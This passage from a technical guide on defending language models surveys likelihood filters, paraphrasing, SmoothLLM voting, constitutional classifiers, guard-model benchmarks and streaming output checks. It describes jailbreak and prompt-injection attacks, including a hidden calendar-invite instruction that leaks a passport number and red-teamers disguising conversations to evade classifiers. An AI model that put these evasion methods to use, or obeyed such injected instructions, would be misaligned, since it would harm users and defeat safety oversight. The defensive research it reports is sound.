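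The model receives the reminder and the hostile instruction in one sequence, so all these methods work only if it follows the developer's sentence rather than the attacker's.

### Likelihood filters

Ordinary prose consists mostly of tokens to which a language model gives a fairly high probability, while an adversarial suffix reads as noise. A likelihood filter measures this with perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. For a text of n tokens:

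log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all n tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10.

Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10, followed by a suffix of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The negative log probability is 2.30 for each ordinary token and 9.21 for each suffix token. The prompt's log perplexity is the average of these, (90 × 2.30 + 10 × 9.21) / 100, or 2.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. A filter with its threshold at a log perplexity of 4 would let the prompt through. A windowed filter that scores each block of 10 tokens separately would flag the last block, which scores 9.21.

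Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter with windows of 10 tokens. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that all of those requests would pass. The filter caught all the suffix attacks on five models. It also flagged between 2.5% and 16% of ordinary instructions, depending on the model that computed the probabilities, with an average of about 9%. Jain and colleagues called losing one in ten legitimate queries "untenable". However, the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) presented a low false positive rate as the method's main advantage.

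A developer can instead choose an acceptable rate of false alarms first and set the threshold to match. Shi and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of a set of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5, the filter detected about 70% of attacks that contained random-looking tokens, but none from two methods in which a language model writes the hostile instruction in normal sentences. Source code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of emails could wrongly flag a much larger share of programmers' prompts.

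In 2023, the likelihood filter seemed hard to evade. When Jain and colleagues made the search algorithm look for suffixes that were fluent as well as effective, its success rate fell sharply, though they warned that better algorithms might change this. Attackers have since found it easier to have a language model write the whole prompt, and a likelihood filter can't catch a harmful request written in fluent English.

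### Paraphrasing the prompt

Another model can rewrite the prompt before the protected model reads it. The rewritten version should keep the user's request but change the exact characters that an adversarial suffix depends on. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT as the paraphraser and tested this defence on three small open models.

| Protected model | Suffix attack, no defence | Suffix attack, paraphrased | Plain harmful request, no suffix |
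|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

After paraphrasing, the first two models answered the attack prompts only as often as they answered plain harmful requests. Alpaca answered nearly all of the plain requests, so removing the suffix made little difference. Paraphrasing thus restores the refusals a model was already trained to give. A harmful request usually stays harmful when reworded, although ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase one, which blocked it before it reached the target model.

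Paraphrasing prompts makes answers slightly worse for legitimate users. In a general test of helpfulness, the models' scores fell by about 10% to 15%, partly because ChatGPT, the paraphraser, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. The loss is probably larger for long prompts where every detail matters, such as contracts or code. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the protected model cannot start until the paraphraser has finished, whereas a classifier can run alongside the model.

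An attacker can also target the paraphraser. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to every defence that depends on a second model. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser can make it repeat a hostile string unchanged, though they expected this to be much harder if the paraphraser were secret.

Jain and colleagues also tried a gentler rewrite that keeps every character but splits words into smaller tokens than usual. On Vicuna, it lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 79% to 52%. However, the model then answered 11% of harmful requests without a suffix, up from 6%, perhaps because its refusal training had covered only text split in the normal way.

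### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took advantage of the fragility of suffixes. Changing a tenth of the characters in a suffix was often enough to make it fail. SmoothLLM uses this in three steps:

1. The software makes N copies of the prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each reply as harmful or harmless.
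3. The software takes a majority vote and returns a randomly chosen reply from the winning side.

If each altered copy fails to produce a harmful reply with probability α, independently of the others, the vote stops the attack with probability:

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α at 80%, the vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time. If α is only 30%, because the hostile prompt usually survives a few typing errors, the vote stops it 15% of the time. Voting therefore stops more attacks than altering a single copy would if the alterations break most copies, and fewer if they don't.

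SmoothLLM, the defence by Robey and colleagues, reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. An adaptive version of the suffix attack did no better than the original. Against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes fluent prompts, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it did much better on GPT-3.5. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic version. Neither guarantee covers a harmful request that a reader could still understand with several letters wrong.

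SmoothLLM needs more computation because the model must answer each prompt N times. Robey and colleagues argued that the attacker needs far more queries, about 256,000 for one suffix against 20 or fewer for the defence. This comparison favours the defender too much, because an attacker can reuse a successful suffix while the service runs the extra copies for every customer. Using only two copies takes much less computation and still cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%. The defence also reduces the quality of answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

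The method also needs a judge that can recognise a harmful reply. A developer with a reliable judge could run the model once and block any harmful reply, so voting is mainly useful if the judge makes mistakes that the vote averages out. Some judges made a systematic mistake, which voting cannot remove. They counted a reply as a jailbreak when the prompt was so heavily altered that the model said the question made no sense.

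*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argued that random character changes reduce quality too much for the protection they give. It proposed rewording each copy of the prompt while keeping its meaning, which requires the extra computation of both paraphrasing and voting.

### Comparisons on Gemini and on seven open models

Shi and colleagues compared several of these defences on Gemini 2.0. In their test, a user asks for a summary of a calendar invitation, and a hidden instruction tells the model to write the user's passport number into the shared event. They used three automated methods to search for effective instructions, first against the undefended model and then against each defence. The table gives the success rate of the best method, which was 100% with no defence.

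| Defence | Attacks designed for the undefended model | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Description and examples of attacks, before the untrusted text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |

The perplexity filter appears to do better against adapted attacks, but an attacker could use the older attacks and succeed 99.8% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search algorithm poor guidance without making the model safer. The warning did surprisingly well for a few lines of text. It told the model not to expose private information, so it could also stop the model from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to. The result covers one kind of theft, and a warning against all harmful actions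 would be harder to write. Paraphrasing and spotlighting had looked much stronger on Gemini 1.5, so developers should repeat such tests when they change models.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested jailbreaks by sending 250 prompts to each of seven open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The prompts included 50 from each of five families: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the rules, and obfuscation, such as encoded text. One of the seven models also graded the replies. It rated 62.3% of replies to obfuscated prompts and 53.4% of replies to hypothetical ones at least partly harmful, compared with 7.7% for direct requests. It rated only 7.1% of replies to obfuscated prompts fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated the grader against human labels, and a preliminary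 check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

The comparison of defences was much smaller. It covered two of the seven models and used 20 prompts, 10 obfuscated and 10 role-play, with one reply to each.

| Defence | Attack success, Mistral-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | not applicable |
| Keyword rules | 35% | 25% | 0 of 10 |
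| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% | not measured |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% | 0 of 10 |
| "Perplexity" filter | 50% | 45% | 0 of 10 |

The self-reminder did best, but the grading makes the size of the improvement doubtful. For this part of the study, Niloy and Rahaman graded replies by searching for a list of refusal phrases. The list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals such as "I can't" when they were written with curly ones. In the main experiment, this error accounted for 49 of the 102 attack successes recorded for Llama-3.1-8B using the list. A reminder that only changed how the model phrased its refusals could therefore look like an effective defence. It is also unknown how often the self-reminder makes the model refuse harmless requests.

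Each prompt counts for five percentage points, so the apparent harm from paraphrasing on Mistral-7B comes from two replies. Blocking none of ten legitimate prompts is also weak evidence that a filter rarely blocks them, because a filter that blocks a fifth of legitimate prompts would get the same result about one time in ten. The "perplexity" filter scored prompts by features such as special characters, signs of encoding and mixtures of languages, without calculating any probabilities. Its failure is therefore evidence against that set of rules, but the experiment did not test filters that calculate likelihood.

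The test favoured the keyword rules because it consisted of role-play and obfuscated prompts, and the rules' nine patterns targeted personas, override commands and encodings. It left out hypothetical framing, which reads like ordinary prose and gives such rules little to match. Even so, more than half as many attacks succeeded against each model with the rules as without them.

### What prompt-side filters are still good for

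Rules and length limits are still useful for discarding copied attacks before a more compute-intensive check runs, and for capping what one user can spend. There is a stronger case for including normalisation in every product, because it helps any later check that reads the text, including a guard model.

Likelihood filters are more useful if a flag leads to something milder than a refusal. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the flagged prompts, or using repeated flags to identify malicious users. If the filter flags 9% of legitimate prompts and paraphrasing makes those answers 10% to 15% worse, average quality falls by only about 1%, and false alarms don't block any legitimate users.

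## Training a classifier to recognise harmful requests

A harmful request in fluent English may contain no odd characters or known phrases, so a filter can catch it only by recognising what it asks for. Developers build such filters by training a language model to label text as harmful or harmless. The training needs thousands of labelled examples, but the developer of a new product has seen few real attacks. Anthropic therefore had language models write the examples from a written policy, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the resulting pair of classifiers, which check prompts and responses for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has since replaced these classifiers, but the paper explains the method in unusual detail.

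### From a written policy to a working classifier

The policy consists of a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones, both in plain English. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, the group most strictly controlled by the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers evading the controls on buying these chemicals. The harmless list is much longer and includes fermentation, batteries, cleaning products and school laboratory procedures.

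Some entries on the harmless list are look-alikes, which share words with the harmful list but not its meaning. For example, the policy forbids help with purifying a nerve agent or designing a release system for a weapon, but allows questions about purifying natural gas or designing a release system for software. Without such pairs, a classifier could learn to react to the word "purification" itself. The harmless list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as building a gun or running a phishing scam, because this classifier was built only to detect requests about chemical weapons. The protected model's own training or another safeguard has to handle those other crimes.

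A language model then writes prompts for the entries on both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic used a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write many of the harmful examples. Another model removes any remaining refusals.

To vary the examples, the developer rewords them, translates them, adds different system prompts and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Each example keeps its label because the changes preserve its meaning. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained with more kinds of change generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. Larger classifiers and more training data also helped. For an early prototype, the researchers used a model to generate additional attacks. They left this material out of the later version because its supposedly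 harmless examples were so close to the forbidden topics that they blurred the boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on the new examples. The input classifier receives each prompt inside a template that describes the task and ends just before the verdict. Training adjusts the model until it gives the correct verdict a high probability, and that probability becomes the classifier's score. Anthropic got better results by starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, than from a finished chatbot. A chatbot's safety training may lead it to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, even though this policy covers only chemical weapons.

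To calibrate the two classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on longer conversations from WildChat;
- false positives on at most 5% of single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, whose requests only sound harmful.

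When the researchers removed the examples generated from the harmless list but kept a general pool of harmless text, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. Including the examples improved robustness by over 40%. A classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so the developer must raise the threshold to stay within the limits on blocking harmless requests, and more attacks then score below the threshold and get through.

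After launch, the developer retrains the classifier on its failures. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic reduced false positives by adding topics to the harmless list when an earlier version had blocked them too often. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's SecWest talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal, Then Building Agents to Beat It* (2026) describes a more automated loop, in which AI agents write new attacks and send them through the live classifier. The team then retrains the classifier on confirmed misses and on legitimate prompts that it wrongly blocked. They release a new version only if it still catches enough attacks and its false positives stay within a fixed limit. The limit on false positives is essential because retraining on missed attacks alone would push the classifier towards blocking everything.

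### How the policy decides a chemistry student's questions

Suppose a chemistry student is writing an essay about chemical weapons and also has laboratory work to do. The table shows how Anthropic's published policy applies to four invented questions.

| Question | Relevant part of the policy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What are nerve agents, in general terms? | The harmless list allows very basic information about chemical weapons | Harmless |
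| How do I grow crystals for tomorrow's school practical? | The harmless list allows school-level laboratory procedures | Harmless |
| How did military factories purify sarin? | The harmful list forbids help with purifying a Schedule 1 chemical | Harmful |
| How do I purify an unrestricted compound for my master's project? | Neither list covers it clearly | Uncertain |

The sarin question is harmful under this policy even if the student only wants a historical detail. The policy classifies requests by subject and level of detail, and the classifier cannot check who is asking. If the policy had only forbidden "dangerous chemistry", the person or model labelling the examples would have had to decide how to classify all four questions.

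Neither list covers the master's project. The harmful list includes only restricted chemicals, and the harmless list covers laboratory work only up to school level, so the score depends on which training examples the question resembles. The errors measured by Sharma and colleagues fit this explanation. Their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so limited knowledge of chemistry was part of the problem. A developer with many university users could also add advanced laboratory work to the harmless list and generate new examples from it.

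### What the first generation achieved

Anthropic's best-known results come from two different systems, and it is easy to credit one system with the other's figures.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Model used to build the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller |
| Test | 183 active red-teamers, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts |
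| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra compute | High, no figure published | 23.7% |

The prototype's red-teamers tried to get answers to ten questions with a single method, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives, but nine contained more than six answers at that standard. Cunningham and colleagues set a lower threshold for a high-risk vulnerability, more than five answers out of eight, so "no universal jailbreak" partly reflects a demanding definition. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of the answers were less useful than their grades suggest, because long replies earned points for general chemistry. When they required as much detail as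 an unprotected model gives, no report had more than five successful answers.

The refusal rate is a more serious objection, because a system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic is unusable, however few attacks get through. The researchers later trained improved classifiers on the prototype's policy. The new classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. But this was a static test, because the red-teamers had written those prompts against the older system.

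The later version's low refusal rate is also less certain because Anthropic measured it on 5,000 conversations, where 0.38% is 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the increase was not statistically significant. Refusals were more common in chemistry conversations. Of 1,000 from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

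Almost all the extra compute went to reading prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that an average request to Claude.ai contained about 19,300 tokens, including earlier turns and attached text, while the reply had about 600. The input classifier therefore read about 97% of the tokens the two classifiers processed. A developer who wants to reduce the extra compute has to screen prompts more efficiently, since a more efficient output classifier would save very little.

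In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on their attacks. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to attack than a real product because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the demo is a better guide to a usable system than the 3,000 hours of testing on the prototype.

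The successful participants mostly disguised the conversation so that the classifiers did not recognise its subject. Cunningham and colleagues later traced part of this weakness to using separate classifiers for prompts and responses, and replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final replacement system adds about 1% to compute.

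### Guard models that developers can download

Few companies can train their own classifier on this scale, so many use an open-weight guard model, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023 by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) on a policy with six categories of harm. Training sets have since grown. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports that the first Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 examples, NVIDIA's 2025 guard model on 514,617, and YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026, on 2.8 million.

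A ready-made guard model also applies its maker's policy on what counts as harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and lets developers choose whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *SalamahBench* (2026) describes three sizes of the model, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, and a variant that judges a reply token by token while the protected model is still generating it.

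Newer guard models let developers write the policy themselves. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3B model that reads a policy in plain language and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence against a protected group. A new rule takes effect as soon as someone writes it, without new examples or retraining. The model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that the software converts how strongly the model's output favours "yes" or "no" into a continuous score, so developers can still calibrate a threshold.

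Other guard models reason in writing before they give a verdict. OpenAI released two in October 2025, with 20B and 120B parameters (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where an explanation matters more than speed. TechInformed reports OpenAI's caveat that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on some complex risks. Reasoning can also be too slow for live chat. The 4B guard model in *AdaGuard* (2026) scored 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, close to the 88.8 of a 26B general model. However, one reported configuration took 7.45 seconds when it reasoned first.

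### Prompting a general model, or training a small one

A developer can also skip training and instruct a general model to judge each prompt against the policy. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using instructions alone, written reasoning, and 32 worked examples. Their fine-tuned classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the three and caused fewer extra refusals. They also cost less because they were built from a smaller model. Adding examples generally improved the prompted classifier but made its prompt longer.

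General models have improved a great deal since then, but applying a detailed policy is still hard for them. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested current models on policies supplied in the prompt. GPT-5.5 did best but cost much more than some close competitors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 averaged just over 52% on the main score, and Gemini-3.5-Flash came close to 50% at the lowest cost of the leading models. Prompting a general model is a sensible way to try out a policy or label a first set of examples, but screening every message this way is expensive.

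Encoder models are the alternative that needs the least computing power. An encoder reads the whole text at once and outputs a score for each label without generating text, so it can be small and fast. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a family of encoders trained on 996 kinds of harmful and harmless content. The developer can choose at run time which labels to look for, but an encoder cannot explain its decision or reason through a long policy.

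### Benchmark results and who produced them

Most published scores for guard models come from the makers of a competing guard model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 models made by other organisations on 79,331 English texts. The table gives some of the results. The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from its figures.

| Model | Harmful texts caught | Precision | Harmless texts flagged |
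|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 47% | 89% | 7% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 73% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 81% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by the share of harmful texts they caught, which puts Qwen3Guard in strict mode first. That setting also flagged nearly half of the harmless texts, too many for use in a chatbot. Comparing Qwen3Guard in loose mode with gpt-oss-safeguard is more informative, because both flagged about 7% of the harmless texts. Qwen3Guard caught almost twice as many harmful ones. Changing how the software treats one label moved Qwen3Guard from first place to tenth, so much of the difference between models may come from their thresholds.

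The test set also limits the conclusions. About 85% of the texts, including every harmless one, come from a collection that an automated tool had scored for toxicity, with 0.5 as the dividing line. A text that scored 0.49 counts as harmless, so some of the false alarms are debatable. The collection is also mostly offensive language rather than requests for dangerous help. Because gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy it receives, its result also depends on how the tester worded the policy.

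Many other studies report F1, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of harmful texts caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model's F1 score is high only if its precision and recall are both high. The next table combines tests from *RealGuard* (2026) and from Stepanov and Smechov, each of which introduces its own guard model. The two papers use different datasets and average F1 differently, so scores are comparable only within one set of tests.

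| Model | Tested by | F1 | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | RealGuard | 68.8 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | RealGuard | 65.5 | 62 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B, which reasons in writing | RealGuard | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| RealGuard 8B, which reasons without writing it out | RealGuard | 82.8 | 57 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B | Stepanov and Smechov | 80.6 | 98 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Stepanov and Smechov | 74.6 | 91 ms |
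| Opir, large | Stepanov and Smechov | 80.5 | 26 ms |
| Opir, edge | Stepanov and Smechov | 62.4 | 9 ms |

The large Opir encoder almost equals the best 8B guard model, Nemotron, at about a quarter of the delay. But Opir's training data included parts of Aegis2 and WildGuard, two collections that also supplied four of the twelve test datasets. On the other eight, Nemotron averages 79 and Opir 76, which is still a small gap for such a difference in speed. The edge model is another 17 milliseconds faster but far less accurate, with an F1 of only 4 on one jailbreak dataset.

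Measured delays depend as much on the test set-up as on the model. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) cites delays of 26 to 36 milliseconds for the GuardReasoner family, while RealGuard measured 792 milliseconds for the 8B version. Accuracy rankings also vary. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a benchmark that European Commission researchers built from 40 datasets. In Harsh and colleagues' test, a Granite Guardian model came fifth.

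### Why accuracy drops on new topics, languages and users

A classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless requests using its training examples, and its behaviour on requests unlike those examples is largely untested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The 8B Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts during training, but the new prompts may also be harder because they present harmful requests as business or research tasks.

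IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points. It was also one of two guard models that sometimes produced harmful content instead of classifying the prompt. A guard model is still a language model, so the software around it should accept only the expected labels and discard any other text.

Training one classifier on every topic is only a partial solution. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 categories of harm. They concluded that different threats need different decision boundaries, which a single model struggles to learn together. The correct label may depend on the level of technical detail in a question about chemicals, or on who is addressed in a threat. They therefore send each prompt to a specialised classifier, which also lets developers add a classifier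 for a new subject without retraining the others.

Classifiers also tend to do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores on toxic prompts for each of ten languages and for 30 others as a group. In strict mode, the 4B model averaged 87 on the ten and 80 on the 30. In loose mode the averages were 61 and 41, so a developer who chooses the loose setting to block fewer legitimate requests gives up more protection in the less common languages. A classifier can also do better in another language than in English. In tests reported by *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 scored 67 in English and 80 in Arabic.

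Different users also write differently. Stepanov and Smechov cite earlier research in which toxicity classifiers trained on social media did much worse on conversations with chatbots, where people give instructions and play roles. Anthropic's classifiers were too strict with chemists, whose legitimate questions resemble forbidden ones more closely than most people's do. A threshold calibrated on general chat can therefore be far too strict for a university laboratory. Before relying on a published score, a developer should label a sample of the product's own traffic and use it to reset the threshold.

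## Checking the response, with and without its prompt

An input classifier has to predict from the prompt whether the model's answer will be harmful, while a check on the response can examine the answer itself. Courses often teach two kinds of response check as one. Validation checks that other software can safely use the model's output, and harm classification assesses whether the content could hurt someone. NobleProg, a training company, lists "validation, filtering, grounding checks" under one heading. Certified, an audio course on AI security, covers required formats and banned content in one episode. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a tutorial for developers, also groups syntax checks with content moderation. But output can pass either check and fail the other, since a recipe for a nerve agent can be valid data and a harmless programming lesson can contain code that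 a web page must not run.

### Validating output before other software uses it

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot takes bookings. The model has to return a date, a time and a number of guests in JSON, a common format for structured data. A schema lists the fields the reply must contain and their types, so ordinary code can reject a reply that has no date or gives the number of guests as "a few". The application can then ask the model to try again.

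OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from a software security non-profit, advises developers to trust a model's output no more than text typed by a user, because users can influence that output through the prompt. If a reply contains JavaScript and the application inserts it into a web page unchanged, the reader's browser may run the script, and an attacker could use it to take over the reader's account. Escaping prevents this by replacing characters with a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser displays as plain text. The right form of escaping depends on the destination, since databases and web pages treat different characters as special.

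OWASP recommends parameterised queries for databases. These protect against hostile values but not against a hostile command that the model writes in full. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chatbot for a query that deletes every table. A syntax check would pass this query because it is correctly formed, so the developer has to limit what the model's database account can do.

Removing personal data requires both validation and judgement. Code can recognise card numbers and email addresses by their patterns and mask them. Detecting that a sentence reveals someone's illness requires a trained model, which will sometimes be wrong.

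### Judging the content of a reply

*3. Output guardrails* (2024) records why the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, added a harm check. Red-teamers had exposed problems that the developers did not think they could fix by rewording the prompt, so they sent each generated answer to GPT-4o in a separate call, with instructions that combined several rules. A separate call for each rule would have made it clearer which rule an answer had broken, but would have been slower and more expensive. For a closed pilot, the developers were willing to miss some bad answers, and they planned to watch the false positive rate closely.

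An output check can catch bad answers to innocent questions. CodeSignal's *Securing Agent Responses with Output Guardrails*, a lesson in an online course, gives the example of a travel assistant that answers a question about nightlife by recommending adult venues. An output check can also catch a harmful answer when the user has disguised the request, and it can spare legitimate users a refusal. An input filter has to pass or block a question about drug overdoses before the model answers, while an output check can let the answer through if it gives advice on preventing them.

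Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, measured the benefit of checking the response along with the prompt. They gave two small guard models either the prompt alone or the prompt with the finished response. The attacks used four published methods of disguising harmful requests, and the harmless prompts came from collections of prompts designed to sound harmful.

| Guard model (0.6B) | Protected model | Attack success, prompt only | Attack success, prompt and response | False refusals, prompt only | False refusals, prompt and response |
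|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o | 55.7% | 30.3% | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | DeepSeek-R1 | 60.7% | 16.3% | 22.1% | 15.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 10.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 11.7% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Checking the response lowered attack success in all four comparisons and false refusals in three. The size of the gain varied greatly, and the test was static. One of the four attack methods already disguises the reply as well as the request. Against that method, Qwen3Guard did slightly worse when it could read GPT-4o's answers, with attack success rising from 68.8% to 73.3%.

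### Stopping a reply while the model is writing it

Most chatbots display a reply as the model generates it. If a classifier needs the complete reply, the developer must either hide the reply until the check has finished or withdraw text that the user may already have read. *PGuard* (2026) notes that a verdict at the end cannot undo that exposure.

A streaming classifier checks a reply while it is still incomplete. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to connect one to an application. In synchronous mode, the software holds back each chunk of text until it passes the check, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the software displays each chunk at once and blocks the rest of the reply if the check later finds a problem. AWS does not offer masking of personal data in asynchronous mode, where the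 user could see the data before the software masked it.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a classifier that works on single tokens:

1. After each new token, the classifier uses the prompt and the reply so far to score how likely the reply is to be harmful.
2. The software counts the tokens whose scores are above a threshold.
3. When the count reaches a chosen number, k, the software stops the reply.

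A small k stops harmful replies sooner but also flags more harmless ones. As Li and colleagues raised k, the classifier's precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies it caught fell from 99% to 91%. They suggest a small k for children's products and a larger one for customer service. On average, their classifier needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply to detect it. But the test replies resembled the training data, and none were written to deceive this classifier.

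Developers can't simply run an ordinary classifier on unfinished text. Li and colleagues trained a 7B model on complete replies, and it passed 93% of harmless replies when it read them whole but only 63% when it judged them token by token. Their streaming classifier of the same size, which they trained with labels for individual tokens, passed 98%.

Streaming also gives a classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, and a single alarm stopped the reply, a harmless reply of 600 tokens would have about a 6% chance of being cut off. The real figure would be lower because scores for neighbouring tokens are closely related, but a long reply is still more likely to be cut off than a short one.

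Some of these errors occur because the classifier judges a sentence before it is complete. Wang and colleagues give the example of the phrase "how to overdose", which a streaming classifier may block even in a passage about prevention. In their system, when a reply is flagged, a second version of the guard model predicts the rest of it and judges the whole. The system stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". With GPT-4o as the protected model, removing this second check raised false refusals from 7.2% to 28.7% but lowered attack success only from 12.5% to 12.0%. The model keeps writing while the second check runs, so an application that displays text immediately may show more of a harmful reply.

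Another solution is to check whole sentences. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) keeps each new sentence in a hidden buffer while a guard model reads it together with the prompt and the earlier sentences. Meanwhile, the protected model writes the next sentence, so the user sees the reply about one sentence late. Across five test sets, the guard detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On one of those sets, it caught 88.7% within two sentences, against 52.8% for the 8B streaming version of Qwen3Guard, at similar false positive rates. But on another set, it flagged 15% of safe replies. A general chatbot would probably need a stricter threshold for flagging replies, even if ordinary conversations caused far fewer false alarms than these test sets.

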